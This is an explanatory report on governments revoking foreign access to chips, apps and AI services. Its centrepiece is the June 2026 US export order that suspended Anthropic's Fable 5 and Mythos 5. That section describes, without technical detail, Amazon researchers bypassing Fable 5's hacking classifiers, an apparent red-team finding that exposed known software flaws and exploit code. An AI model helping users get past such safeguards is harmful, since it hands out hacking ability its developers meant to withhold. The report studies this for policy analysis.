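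A government that lifts an export control as part of a deal can bring it back in the next negotiation. China has suspended its October controls and its gallium ban but repealed neither, so it could restore them without drafting new rules.

### How stocks soften a cutoff

A customer that already owns a chip can keep using it for years. India likewise kept the Canadian reactor whose plutonium it had used. By 1969, an Indian plant was making half the first fuel load for a Canadian-designed power station in Rajasthan. Stored chemicals helped South Korean chipmakers keep producing in 2019 while they looked for other suppliers.

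Design software gives customers less protection against a cutoff because, although it mostly runs on their own computers, their licences expire. A Chinese engineer could keep working in June 2025, but without updates or technical help. The halt lasted 40 days, which was probably short enough for many firms to withstand. ZTE was much more vulnerable because it needed a steady supply of new parts, and it was in serious trouble within a month.

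Users of a hosted service have no stockpile, so Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours of the government's order. People who rent chips in someone else's data centre, the subject of a new US rule in November 2026, face the same risk, even though chips are physical goods.

Governments also have a reason to act without warning, because buyers can stockpile before a restriction takes effect. Huawei used its 120-day grace period in 2020 to collect as many chips as it could, which delayed the effect the US Commerce Department wanted. A letter that takes effect on receipt prevents this kind of last-minute stockpiling.

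## How often do governments ban foreign apps at home?

Governments block foreign apps far more often than they cut off foreign customers. The digital-rights group Access Now and its partners documented 94 blocks of communications platforms in 2025 across 40 countries, or about one country in five, up from 58 blocks in 27 countries in 2023 (Rosson and Anthonio 2026, *Rising repression meets global resistance*). In most of these cases, officials were trying to control what people could read and say, and the foreign owner mattered little, unlike in the American campaign against TikTok. Bans aimed at the owner are rarer and tend to last much longer.

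### How a ban reaches the user

What users lose in a host-side ban depends on which companies receive the government's orders.

Ordering app stores to remove an app stops new downloads but leaves the app on phones that already have it. When the United States tried to ban TikTok and the Chinese messaging app WeChat in 2020, the law firm Wiley warned in *Commerce Department Identifies Prohibited WeChat TikTok Transactions* (2020) that existing users would probably stop getting updates, including security patches. A ban meant to protect people's data can therefore make existing users less secure.

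Some orders go further and cover hosting and payment firms. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2020) also planned to stop American companies from hosting WeChat and TikTok, speeding up delivery of their content or processing WeChat payments. These rules applied to businesses, not individual users, but they could still have severely restricted the service, according to Steptoe's *US Commerce Department Identifies Prohibited Transactions Involving WeChat and TikTok* (2020).

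Internet providers can cut off existing users at once by refusing to connect them to the app's addresses. Users can often get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another country. When Brazil blocked the social network X in 2024, its Supreme Court threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (then almost $9,000) a day for anyone who used a VPN to reach the site.

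The 2024 US law against TikTok fines app stores and hosting firms, not individual users, up to $5,000 for each user they help access the app, according to the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals*. With 170 million American users, the theoretical maximum fine is $850 billion, so even a small chance of enforcement gives these firms a strong reason to comply.

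Regulators can also give orders to the foreign company itself. For example, a privacy regulator may tell it to stop handling residents' data, and the company then has to block users in that country to comply. This works only if the company accepts the regulator's authority or has something to lose in the country.

### In what sense is an app dual-use?

A foreign government can use an app in three main ways. It can collect data, such as the movements of soldiers who carry the app on their phones. It can influence opinion by choosing what people see. It can also exploit the access that the app's maker has to the device. This third use is the strongest reason to call software dual-use. An antivirus program has to read almost every file on a computer and install updates from its maker, so a hostile government that controlled the maker could steal files or plant malware.

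The Commerce Department argued more broadly in 2020 that TikTok and WeChat took part in China's "civil-military fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between companies and the armed forces. When the Supreme Court upheld the later TikTok law, it relied on the risk that China could collect data from 170 million Americans, and stressed that its ruling was narrow.

The label fits many other bans poorly. India's 2020 list included a make-up app, a battery saver and several selfie editors. Some of these may have collected a lot of data, but India didn't publish evidence for individual apps. In March 2025, Albania banned TikTok for a year after one teenager killed another. That was a child-safety measure with no military aspect. Cases like this should be counted as losses of access to foreign apps, but not as security cutoffs.

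### India's 59 apps

On 29 June 2020, India announced that it was blocking 59 apps, including TikTok, which had about 200 million users there. Within a day TikTok had disappeared from Indian app stores and stopped working on phones.

The technology ministry used section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets it block content to protect the country's sovereignty, defence or public order. It invoked an emergency procedure, so the companies could argue their case only afterwards. The ministry said the apps were secretly sending users' data to servers abroad (Press Information Bureau, *Government of India Bans 59 mobile apps*, 2020). Its statement did not mention China or the fighting on the Himalayan border two weeks earlier, in which 20 Indian soldiers had died. News reports, including DW's *India bans TikTok and other Chinese apps* (2020), immediately linked the ban to both.

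The clash explains the timing of the first ban, since the complaints about data were already years old. India then blocked 47 more apps in July, 118 in September and 43 in November, bringing the total for 2020 to 267. It made the first ban permanent in January 2021 and blocked another 54 apps in February 2022. A few products have come back under Indian control, such as the fashion app Shein, which returned in 2025 through a partnership with the Indian conglomerate Reliance.

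### TikTok and Kaspersky in the United States

The first American ban on TikTok would have been almost as sudden as India's. On 18 September 2020 the Commerce Department announced that app stores had to drop TikTok and WeChat in two days. A judge blocked the WeChat rules that weekend. According to Thompson Hine's *Walmart Oracle Deal and Federal Court Injunction Delay Commerce Ban* (2020), Commerce postponed the TikTok deadline to 27 September while Oracle and Walmart negotiated a deal. Another judge stopped the download ban hours before it was due to begin, and President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021.

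Congress was slower but gave the government a firmer legal basis. An early version of its bill allowed ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, 180 days to sell the app, according to *House Report 118-417*. The final law allowed 270 days.

TikTok shut itself down in the United States on the evening of 18 January 2025, a few hours before the law took effect. It came back 14 hours later, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. Apple and Google were more cautious about the fines and kept the app out of their stores until 13 February. Until then, Americans could not install TikTok on a new phone, although people who already had the app could keep using it.

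Trump then postponed enforcement repeatedly until a joint venture controlled by American investors took over the US business on 22 January 2026. ByteDance kept just under 20%, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). The law treats a 20% stake held by Chinese owners as foreign control, which probably explains the figure. The new company licenses its recommendation algorithm from ByteDance. This seems to conflict with the law, which required the president to find that the two sides would not cooperate on running such an algorithm. But the law left that judgement to the president, and Trump had approved the plan in September 2025.

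The American ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus maker, received less attention but had more effect. On 20 June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited new sales from 20 July and updates from 29 September, arguing that Russia could force the company to hand over data or install malware. Antivirus software is of little use without updates, so the September date was the effective cutoff for existing customers. They had 101 days' notice, which puts the case outside the 30-day definition. Kaspersky closed its American business, and in September it replaced its program on many customers' computers with another company's product, which surprised some customers.

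### Russia, Brazil and Nepal

Russia blocked Facebook and Twitter on 4 March 2022, eight days after it invaded Ukraine. Its regulator said Facebook had discriminated against Russian state media. Russia then blocked Instagram, with three days' warning, after the app's owner, Meta, temporarily allowed some users to call for violence against Russian soldiers. It blocked the messaging apps Signal and Discord in 2024 and restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram in August 2025. The regulator gave a different reason nearly every time, but each step moved Russians away from services the state could not control.

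A Supreme Court judge ordered Brazil's block on X. The company had refused to suspend accounts that the court accused of spreading disinformation, and had closed its Brazilian office. On 28 August 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a legal representative in the country. It did not, and on 30 August he told internet providers to block the platform. He also told Apple and Google to remove VPN apps, but suspended that part of the order within hours. X eventually named a representative, blocked the accounts and paid its fines, and Brazilians regained access on 8 October, 38 days after the block took effect.

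In late August 2025, Nepal gave foreign platforms seven days to register with the government. On 4 September it blocked 26 that had not, including Facebook, WhatsApp and YouTube. TikTok had registered, so it stayed online. Young people already angry about corruption protested on 8 September, and police killed 19 people that day. The government lifted the block that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day. The largest protests came after the block and were partly a response to it, although UN Geneva (2026) describes the suspension as coming "amid political unrest".

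### AI services

Several governments have already blocked AI chatbots, which became popular with the public only in late 2022. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, was the first to act against a major one. On 31 March 2023 it published an order requiring OpenAI to stop handling Italians' data immediately. The regulator cited a leak of some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details, the lack of a legal basis for training on personal data, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age question and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

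DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose chatbot became popular in January 2025, cooperated much less with the same regulator. It argued that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already gone from Italian app stores by then, but people who had installed it reported that it still worked, so the order's effect on existing users was uncertain. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek did not negotiate a quick return.

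South Korea instead reached an agreement with DeepSeek, which stopped new downloads there on 15 February 2025 while it fixed problems the privacy regulator had found, and resumed them on 28 April. Existing users could keep using the app throughout, so this does not count as a revocation, although headlines called it a ban.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, in January 2026 because it had been producing fake sexual pictures of real people. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, according to Haberler's *Yapay zeka uygulamaları birçok ülkede cinsel içerik ve istismar nedeniyle soruşturuluyor* (2026). Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after the company promised safeguards.

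Regulators can also fine a foreign app without banning it. Italy fined the chatbot company Character.AI €158,000 in July 2026 over data protection and weak age checks, with no reported block, according to The News International's *Italy fines Character.AI over age verification failures* (2026). *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in the same month, a Chinese rule made ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdraw their AI-companion apps, but this was not a host-side ban because the products were domestic.

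The national actions against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok all came from regulators worried about privacy or harmful content. Governments have so far dealt with their security worries about AI mainly by restricting its use on their own computers.

### Bans on government devices

When a government bans an app only from government devices, the public can still use it. Australia and Taiwan imposed such bans on DeepSeek within weeks of its rise in early 2025, and several South Korean ministries blocked it too.

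In late July 2026, the United States ordered its federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, but it did not publish the order until 19 October, according to *DeepSeek fires back at U.S.federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026). Officials cited DeepSeek's servers in China and the risk that Chinese authorities could access sensitive American data. The order did not affect private computers or personal use, according to *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026), although some coverage called it an American ban on DeepSeek.

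The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so an American firm can run one on its own servers inside a product with a different name. Agencies will struggle to find all of these products. A nationwide ban would face the same problem on a larger scale, because blocking DeepSeek's app would not affect copies of its models that people already have.

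Governments restrict friendly countries' AI as well. In October 2026 Sweden blocked the browser versions of ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude on government work computers, according to Sigmalive's *Ευρωπαϊκή χώρα μπλοκάρει ChatGPT και Claude στους κυβερνητικούς υπολογιστές* (2026). A review had found staff using them for official work without an agreement to protect the data. Staff could use Microsoft's Copilot, which had such an agreement, so the objection was to the lack of one rather than to American ownership.

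Governments sometimes ban an app from official devices before banning it nationally. A device ban is a sign of official distrust, but it is a poor predictor of what will happen to ordinary users. The United States told agencies to remove Kaspersky software in 2017, almost seven years before it stopped sales to the public. Congress banned TikTok from federal devices in December 2022, 16 months before it passed the wider law. Federal procurement rules still keep the app off contractors' systems used for government work, as OPM's *RFO Deviation Part 40* sets out. Britain, Canada and many other countries took TikTok off official phones in 2023 but never blocked it for the public.

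### What the counts include

Access Now's widely quoted total of 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025 is much too broad for estimating the risk to a foreign app. It includes damage by foreign armies, shutdowns by rebel groups, and cuts to the whole internet. Russia's many regional shutdowns are an example of the last kind, and officials often justified them as a defence against drones, according to *Breaking records, breaking connections*.

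The 94 platform blocks are a closer measure of app bans. Facebook was blocked most often, with 31 blocks, followed by WhatsApp with 27 and TikTok with 16. But the total counts very different events equally, including TikTok's 14 hours offline in the United States, a two-day block on Facebook in Papua New Guinea, and Lithuania's block on two Russian social networks under EU sanctions. Access Now relies on technical measurements, news reports and personal accounts, so it misses some cases and revises its counts for earlier years. Better detection could explain part of the increase since 2023, but probably not all of it, because the increase is so large.

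Other trackers give different rankings because they count different things. Myanmar had the most shutdowns in Access Now's data for 2025. India had by far the most in the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026). But when the Internet Society counted days instead of events, China came first because of a single block that had lasted longer than any other. Counting events ranks a government that blocks an app for every school exam above one that blocks it permanently.

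Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, tracks laws through each stage, which is useful for spotting a ban months ahead. For example, it has an entry for the House vote on the TikTok bill in April 2024, *Passed Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (HR 8038)* (2024), filed under "Prohibition of goods and services". Counting entries would overstate the number of bans, since one law can produce several entries and some bills never pass.

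### Official reasons and actual triggers

| Case | Legal tool | Trigger and official reason | Notice | Duration and ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 59 apps, 2020 | Emergency blocking order | Border clash; officially, data security | Less than a day | Permanent since 2021; a few apps have returned |
| US, TikTok and WeChat, 2020 | Executive orders | No single event; officially, data security | Two days | Courts stopped it before it began |
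| US, Kaspersky, 2024 | Commerce Department ban | No single event; officially, Russian control | 30 days for sales, 101 for updates | No end known |
| US, TikTok, 2025 | Act of Congress | No single event; officially, Chinese control | 270 days | 14 hours offline; sale in January 2026 |
| Russia, Facebook, 2022 | Regulator's order | Invasion of Ukraine; officially, bias against Russian media | None | No end known |
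| Brazil, X, 2024 | Court order | X had no legal representative | About a day after the ultimatum expired | 38 days; X complied |
| Nepal, 26 platforms, 2025 | Government order | Platforms had not registered | Seven days | Four days; deadly protests |
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | Privacy order | Data leak and privacy failings | None | Four weeks; OpenAI made changes |
| Italy, DeepSeek, 2025 | Privacy order | Company rejected European law | None | No end known; partial effect |
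| South Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | Agreement with regulator | Privacy failings | None known | 72 days, new downloads only |
| Indonesia and Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | Regulators' blocks | Fake sexual images | None known | 22 and 12 days; company promised safeguards |

Judges and privacy regulators usually have to say what a company did wrong. In Brazil and in the ChatGPT case, their stated reasons matched the visible triggers, and they told the company what to fix. X, ChatGPT and Grok all came back within six weeks, after their owners agreed to make the required changes.

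Ministers facing a crisis have more freedom to choose the reason they give for a ban. India cited data collection when it banned TikTok two weeks after a deadly border clash. Papua New Guinea's police minister cited misinformation and pornography as the reasons for blocking Facebook, but the block coincided with a court date for the prime minister in a corruption case. An app maker can do little about a trigger that officials will not name. Moving all of TikTok's Indian data to Mumbai, for example, would not have resolved the border dispute.

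## What happened when the United States cut foreign access to two AI models in June 2026?

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release, and let the company restore them 18 days later. The order covered only foreigners, but Americans lost access too. No court has decided whether export law authorized the order.

### From release to restoration

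Anthropic released both models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking.

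On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. The government called Anthropic at 1 pm on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source told Axios, but the company left them running.

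The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. He wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic needed an individual licence to export either model to any country or foreign person, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

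Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, and two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. The list of approved organisations held more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

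Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by about midday on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Some users still had to wait when the controls ended. Anthropic had not yet restored Fable 5 on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, through which many businesses use its models. It was also still discussing with the government when to give Mythos 5 to more of its American and foreign partners, even though this no longer required a licence. Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier, which blocks harmless coding requests more often and passes them to an older model.

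### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic could not comply just by blocking users in other countries, because American export law broadly treats anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident as foreign, wherever they are. The order therefore covered a French student in Boston but not her American flatmate, even though the two might share an internet connection. Email addresses and payment cards don't show citizenship either. Anthropic would have had to check every customer's proof of citizenship or permanent residency, but the order took effect immediately.

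Lutnick seems to have understood this. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that the company could not keep the model available under these terms, Lutnick replied, "That's the point", according to a post by the reporter Amrith Ramkumar that the website Backlist reproduced. This is one reporter's account, but it fits officials' demand that afternoon that Anthropic take the models down altogether. If it is accurate, Lutnick used an export order to recall a product and expected Americans to lose access too.

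The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. This might keep the model from some of the researchers best able to fix the problem, as Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

Close allies were not exempt. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

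### The administration's account

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, gave the fullest public account. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

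Other officials also presented the order as a last resort. They told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned Amodei that he was making a bad decision (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and paused access.

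In the letter itself, Lutnick instead cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

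### Anthropic's account

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening. It said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that no company can make a model's safeguards perfect, so recalling models over one narrow failure would halt nearly all new releases if the rule applied to everyone.

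Anthropic complained that the order followed no transparent process and rested on no established technical facts. The company did not object to the government having a power to stop dangerous releases. Amodei had called for such a power in an essay days earlier, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

Anthropic also said it had received almost no warning. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times of the planned release and that nobody had objected.

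By 30 June Anthropic had tested whether other models could reproduce Amazon's findings, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. Anthropic also acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

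### Which account holds up better?

The government and Anthropic agree that Amazon got past a safeguard and that Anthropic did not withdraw the model when officials asked. They disagree about what the bypass unlocked. Officials said it gave access to dangerous hacking abilities, according to Fortune (2026), and one told Axios that the government did not have the same worry about other companies' models because none had reached the level of Mythos. Fable 5 has the same underlying abilities as Mythos, so a serious failure of its safeguards would give users access to them. Anthropic replied that this bypass had not done so.

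The public evidence favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at the company's invitation, told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the findings. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, CAISI, had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. By late June, the government had not publicly explained its technical case, so outsiders could not assess it.

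Some people suspected that the export order was motivated by a grudge, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order by recalling that he had thrown Anthropic out of his building. Sacks denied that the dispute and the order were connected. Courts have since split over the Pentagon's measures. A federal judge found them illegal and baseless in August, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), but a divided appeals panel in Washington later sided with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

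Hostility may have made officials less patient, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Amazon's report came first, and two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company, while the company's source said the first call came at 1 pm. By the source's account, the letter arrived four hours and 21 minutes after that call. In Axios' chronology, the 90 minutes ended almost three hours before the letter arrived, although Spencer Fane describes them as time to comply with it.

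### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick lifted the controls in return for three commitments from Anthropic. According to a letter that Reuters had seen, the company agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Anthropic had already trained the new classifier, which it said blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In its own announcement it also promised more than Lutnick had listed:

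- earlier government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
- quick notice to officials of significant jailbreaks
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry

It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale of how severe a jailbreak is. A shared scale might have helped in June, when the two sides had no agreed way to decide whether a jailbreak was serious enough to justify a recall.

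Commerce can reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Lutnick had kept a similar right on 26 June and also reserved the power to change the list of approved organisations at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Spencer Fane notes that the final letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm represented a customer that sued over the order, so it is hardly neutral, but it is right that the letter gives customers nothing to rely on.

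### The two provisions behind the order

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 USC 4817, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

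Neither fits the order well. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities of these models gave Commerce some basis to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. Commerce could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Canada, but that argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost anything sold online.

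On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the process of interagency review and public notice in the second provision, section 4817, before it treated the models as emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

### Is a reply from a hosted model an export?

Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a contract. Her question goes to one of Anthropic's servers, where the model runs and sends back an answer. Export law applies only if something controlled has been exported, and Rozenshtein considers three things that might qualify.

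The most natural candidate is the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that make it work. Anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so the lawyer doesn't receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who handle them.

The model's answer does cross the border. Export rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein argues that this could include some of what a model writes, such as help with software for cyberattacks, but not advice on a contract. On this theory, banning all use makes sense only if Anthropic's filters cannot reliably block dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

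Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter. The letter's wording weakens the theory, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Lutnick required a licence for the models themselves and did not mention individual answers or identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make.

The only remaining legal basis for the order is access to the running model. For foreigners inside the United States, whether that basis holds depends on the meaning of "release", because a deemed export is a release of technology or source code. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that a release has to reveal the technology. Briefly seeing an item is not necessarily enough, and neither is theoretical access to it. A person chatting with Fable 5 does not see its weights, source code or design.

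For users abroad, the obstacle is how Commerce has treated cloud services. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that using software on someone else's server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website after it sent the letter.

Commerce's best reply is probably that users could *distill* a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, so enough access might amount to a partial copy. Anthropic would struggle to dismiss this, because it has accused foreign laboratories of distilling its models. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that engineers can also work backwards from object code to source code, with effort, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. By the same reasoning, a chat with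 a model probably isn't a release just because the answers could be used for distillation.

The House has also acted as if BIS lacks this power. In January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of items under its jurisdiction. This is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

Commerce's case is therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign staff with access to the weights and weakest for ordinary users, who made up nearly all of those affected. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models it covers. Treasury sanctions are another option and already cover some cloud services, but the law behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

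### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

The only known court challenge to the order came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic did not join the case.

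Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That was probably an exaggeration, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days when Legion lost it, and Anthropic's older models kept working.

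The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (31 July 2026). The court never ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export. Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules and Nayara's case against Microsoft also ended without a lasting ruling once the dispute had eased. A government that reverses a cutoff within weeks can usually avoid a judgment and can make the same legal claim again later.

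### What was new

| Fact | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Anthropic, United States |
| Users hit | The order covered all foreign nationals; everyone lost access, including Americans |
| Legal tool | Is-informed letter under 15 CFR 744.22 and 50 USC 4817 |
| Trigger | Amazon's report of a jailbreak; officially, the risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
| Notice | None in law; in practice Fable 5 stopped answering at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived at 5:21 pm |
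| Duration | About 18 days for Fable 5; about two weeks or more for Mythos 5 |
| Ending | Partly lifted on 26 June and fully on 30 June, after Anthropic made commitments; Commerce may reimpose the controls |

Commerce had sent is-informed letters to chip and design-software companies before, but Just Security stresses that this order's breadth was unprecedented. The earlier letters restricted sales to China, while this one covered Canada, Britain and every other ally. The models had also been free of export controls before the letter. According to Nolan, the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

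Commerce also claimed for the first time that a model itself is a controlled technology and that letting someone use it is an export. If these legal claims stand, they apply to much more than chatbots. Mayer Brown warns that any company selling AI through the cloud could receive a similar letter, particularly if its product finds software flaws.

The cutoff ended as the chip disputes had, with officials citing security and then settling for conditions. ZTE paid a fine and replaced its board, and Nvidia had to share its revenue. This time, Anthropic gave the government a role in testing its future models.

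## What rules now decide which foreigners can use advanced AI?

Since the Commerce Department lifted its June order on Anthropic's models, the United States has mostly influenced who gets new AI models first, and has not taken away released ones. Its firmest new rule concerns chips and, since 19 November 2026, has restricted how much American computing power data centres anywhere may rent to Chinese companies. China has proposed controls on AI technology exports that would reportedly still let foreigners use Chinese models online.

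### The unpublished American review

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers may then volunteer covered models for review. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to plan for up to 30 days of government access before release.

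Officials finished the framework for these reviews in early August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework was due to exempt lower-cost "open" models. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

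OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best example of how the reviews work in practice. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June but instead started with a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government had asked for the limit. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who the partners were, while the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) says the government vetted them. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, 12 days after the limited release began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

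Nobody lost a model they already had, and the limit applied to Americans as well as foreigners. It withheld something new.

The executive order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the government has created a licensing system anyway, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a persistent critic of Trump, but this part of the argument is hard to dismiss. In the one known case where a company turned down such a request, Commerce sent it an export order the same day. Companies can still refuse, but no public rule sets a penalty for doing so, so they cannot know what the consequences would be.

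### Trusted partners, and whether any are foreign

Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose who got early access to their strongest cybersecurity models, through programs called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was now choosing, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the partner lists for both programs now need government approval.

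A White House official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' AI releases. Both accounts could be accurate, since officials can object to a name on the list without approving or blocking the release itself. Membership is highly sought after, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, but outsiders have little idea how the scheme works.

The little that is public suggests that foreign organisations have to wait for access. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, it again limited access to American organisations and said it was working with the government to add international partners "as quickly as possible".

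Britain's AI Security Institute was one of those left out. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners.

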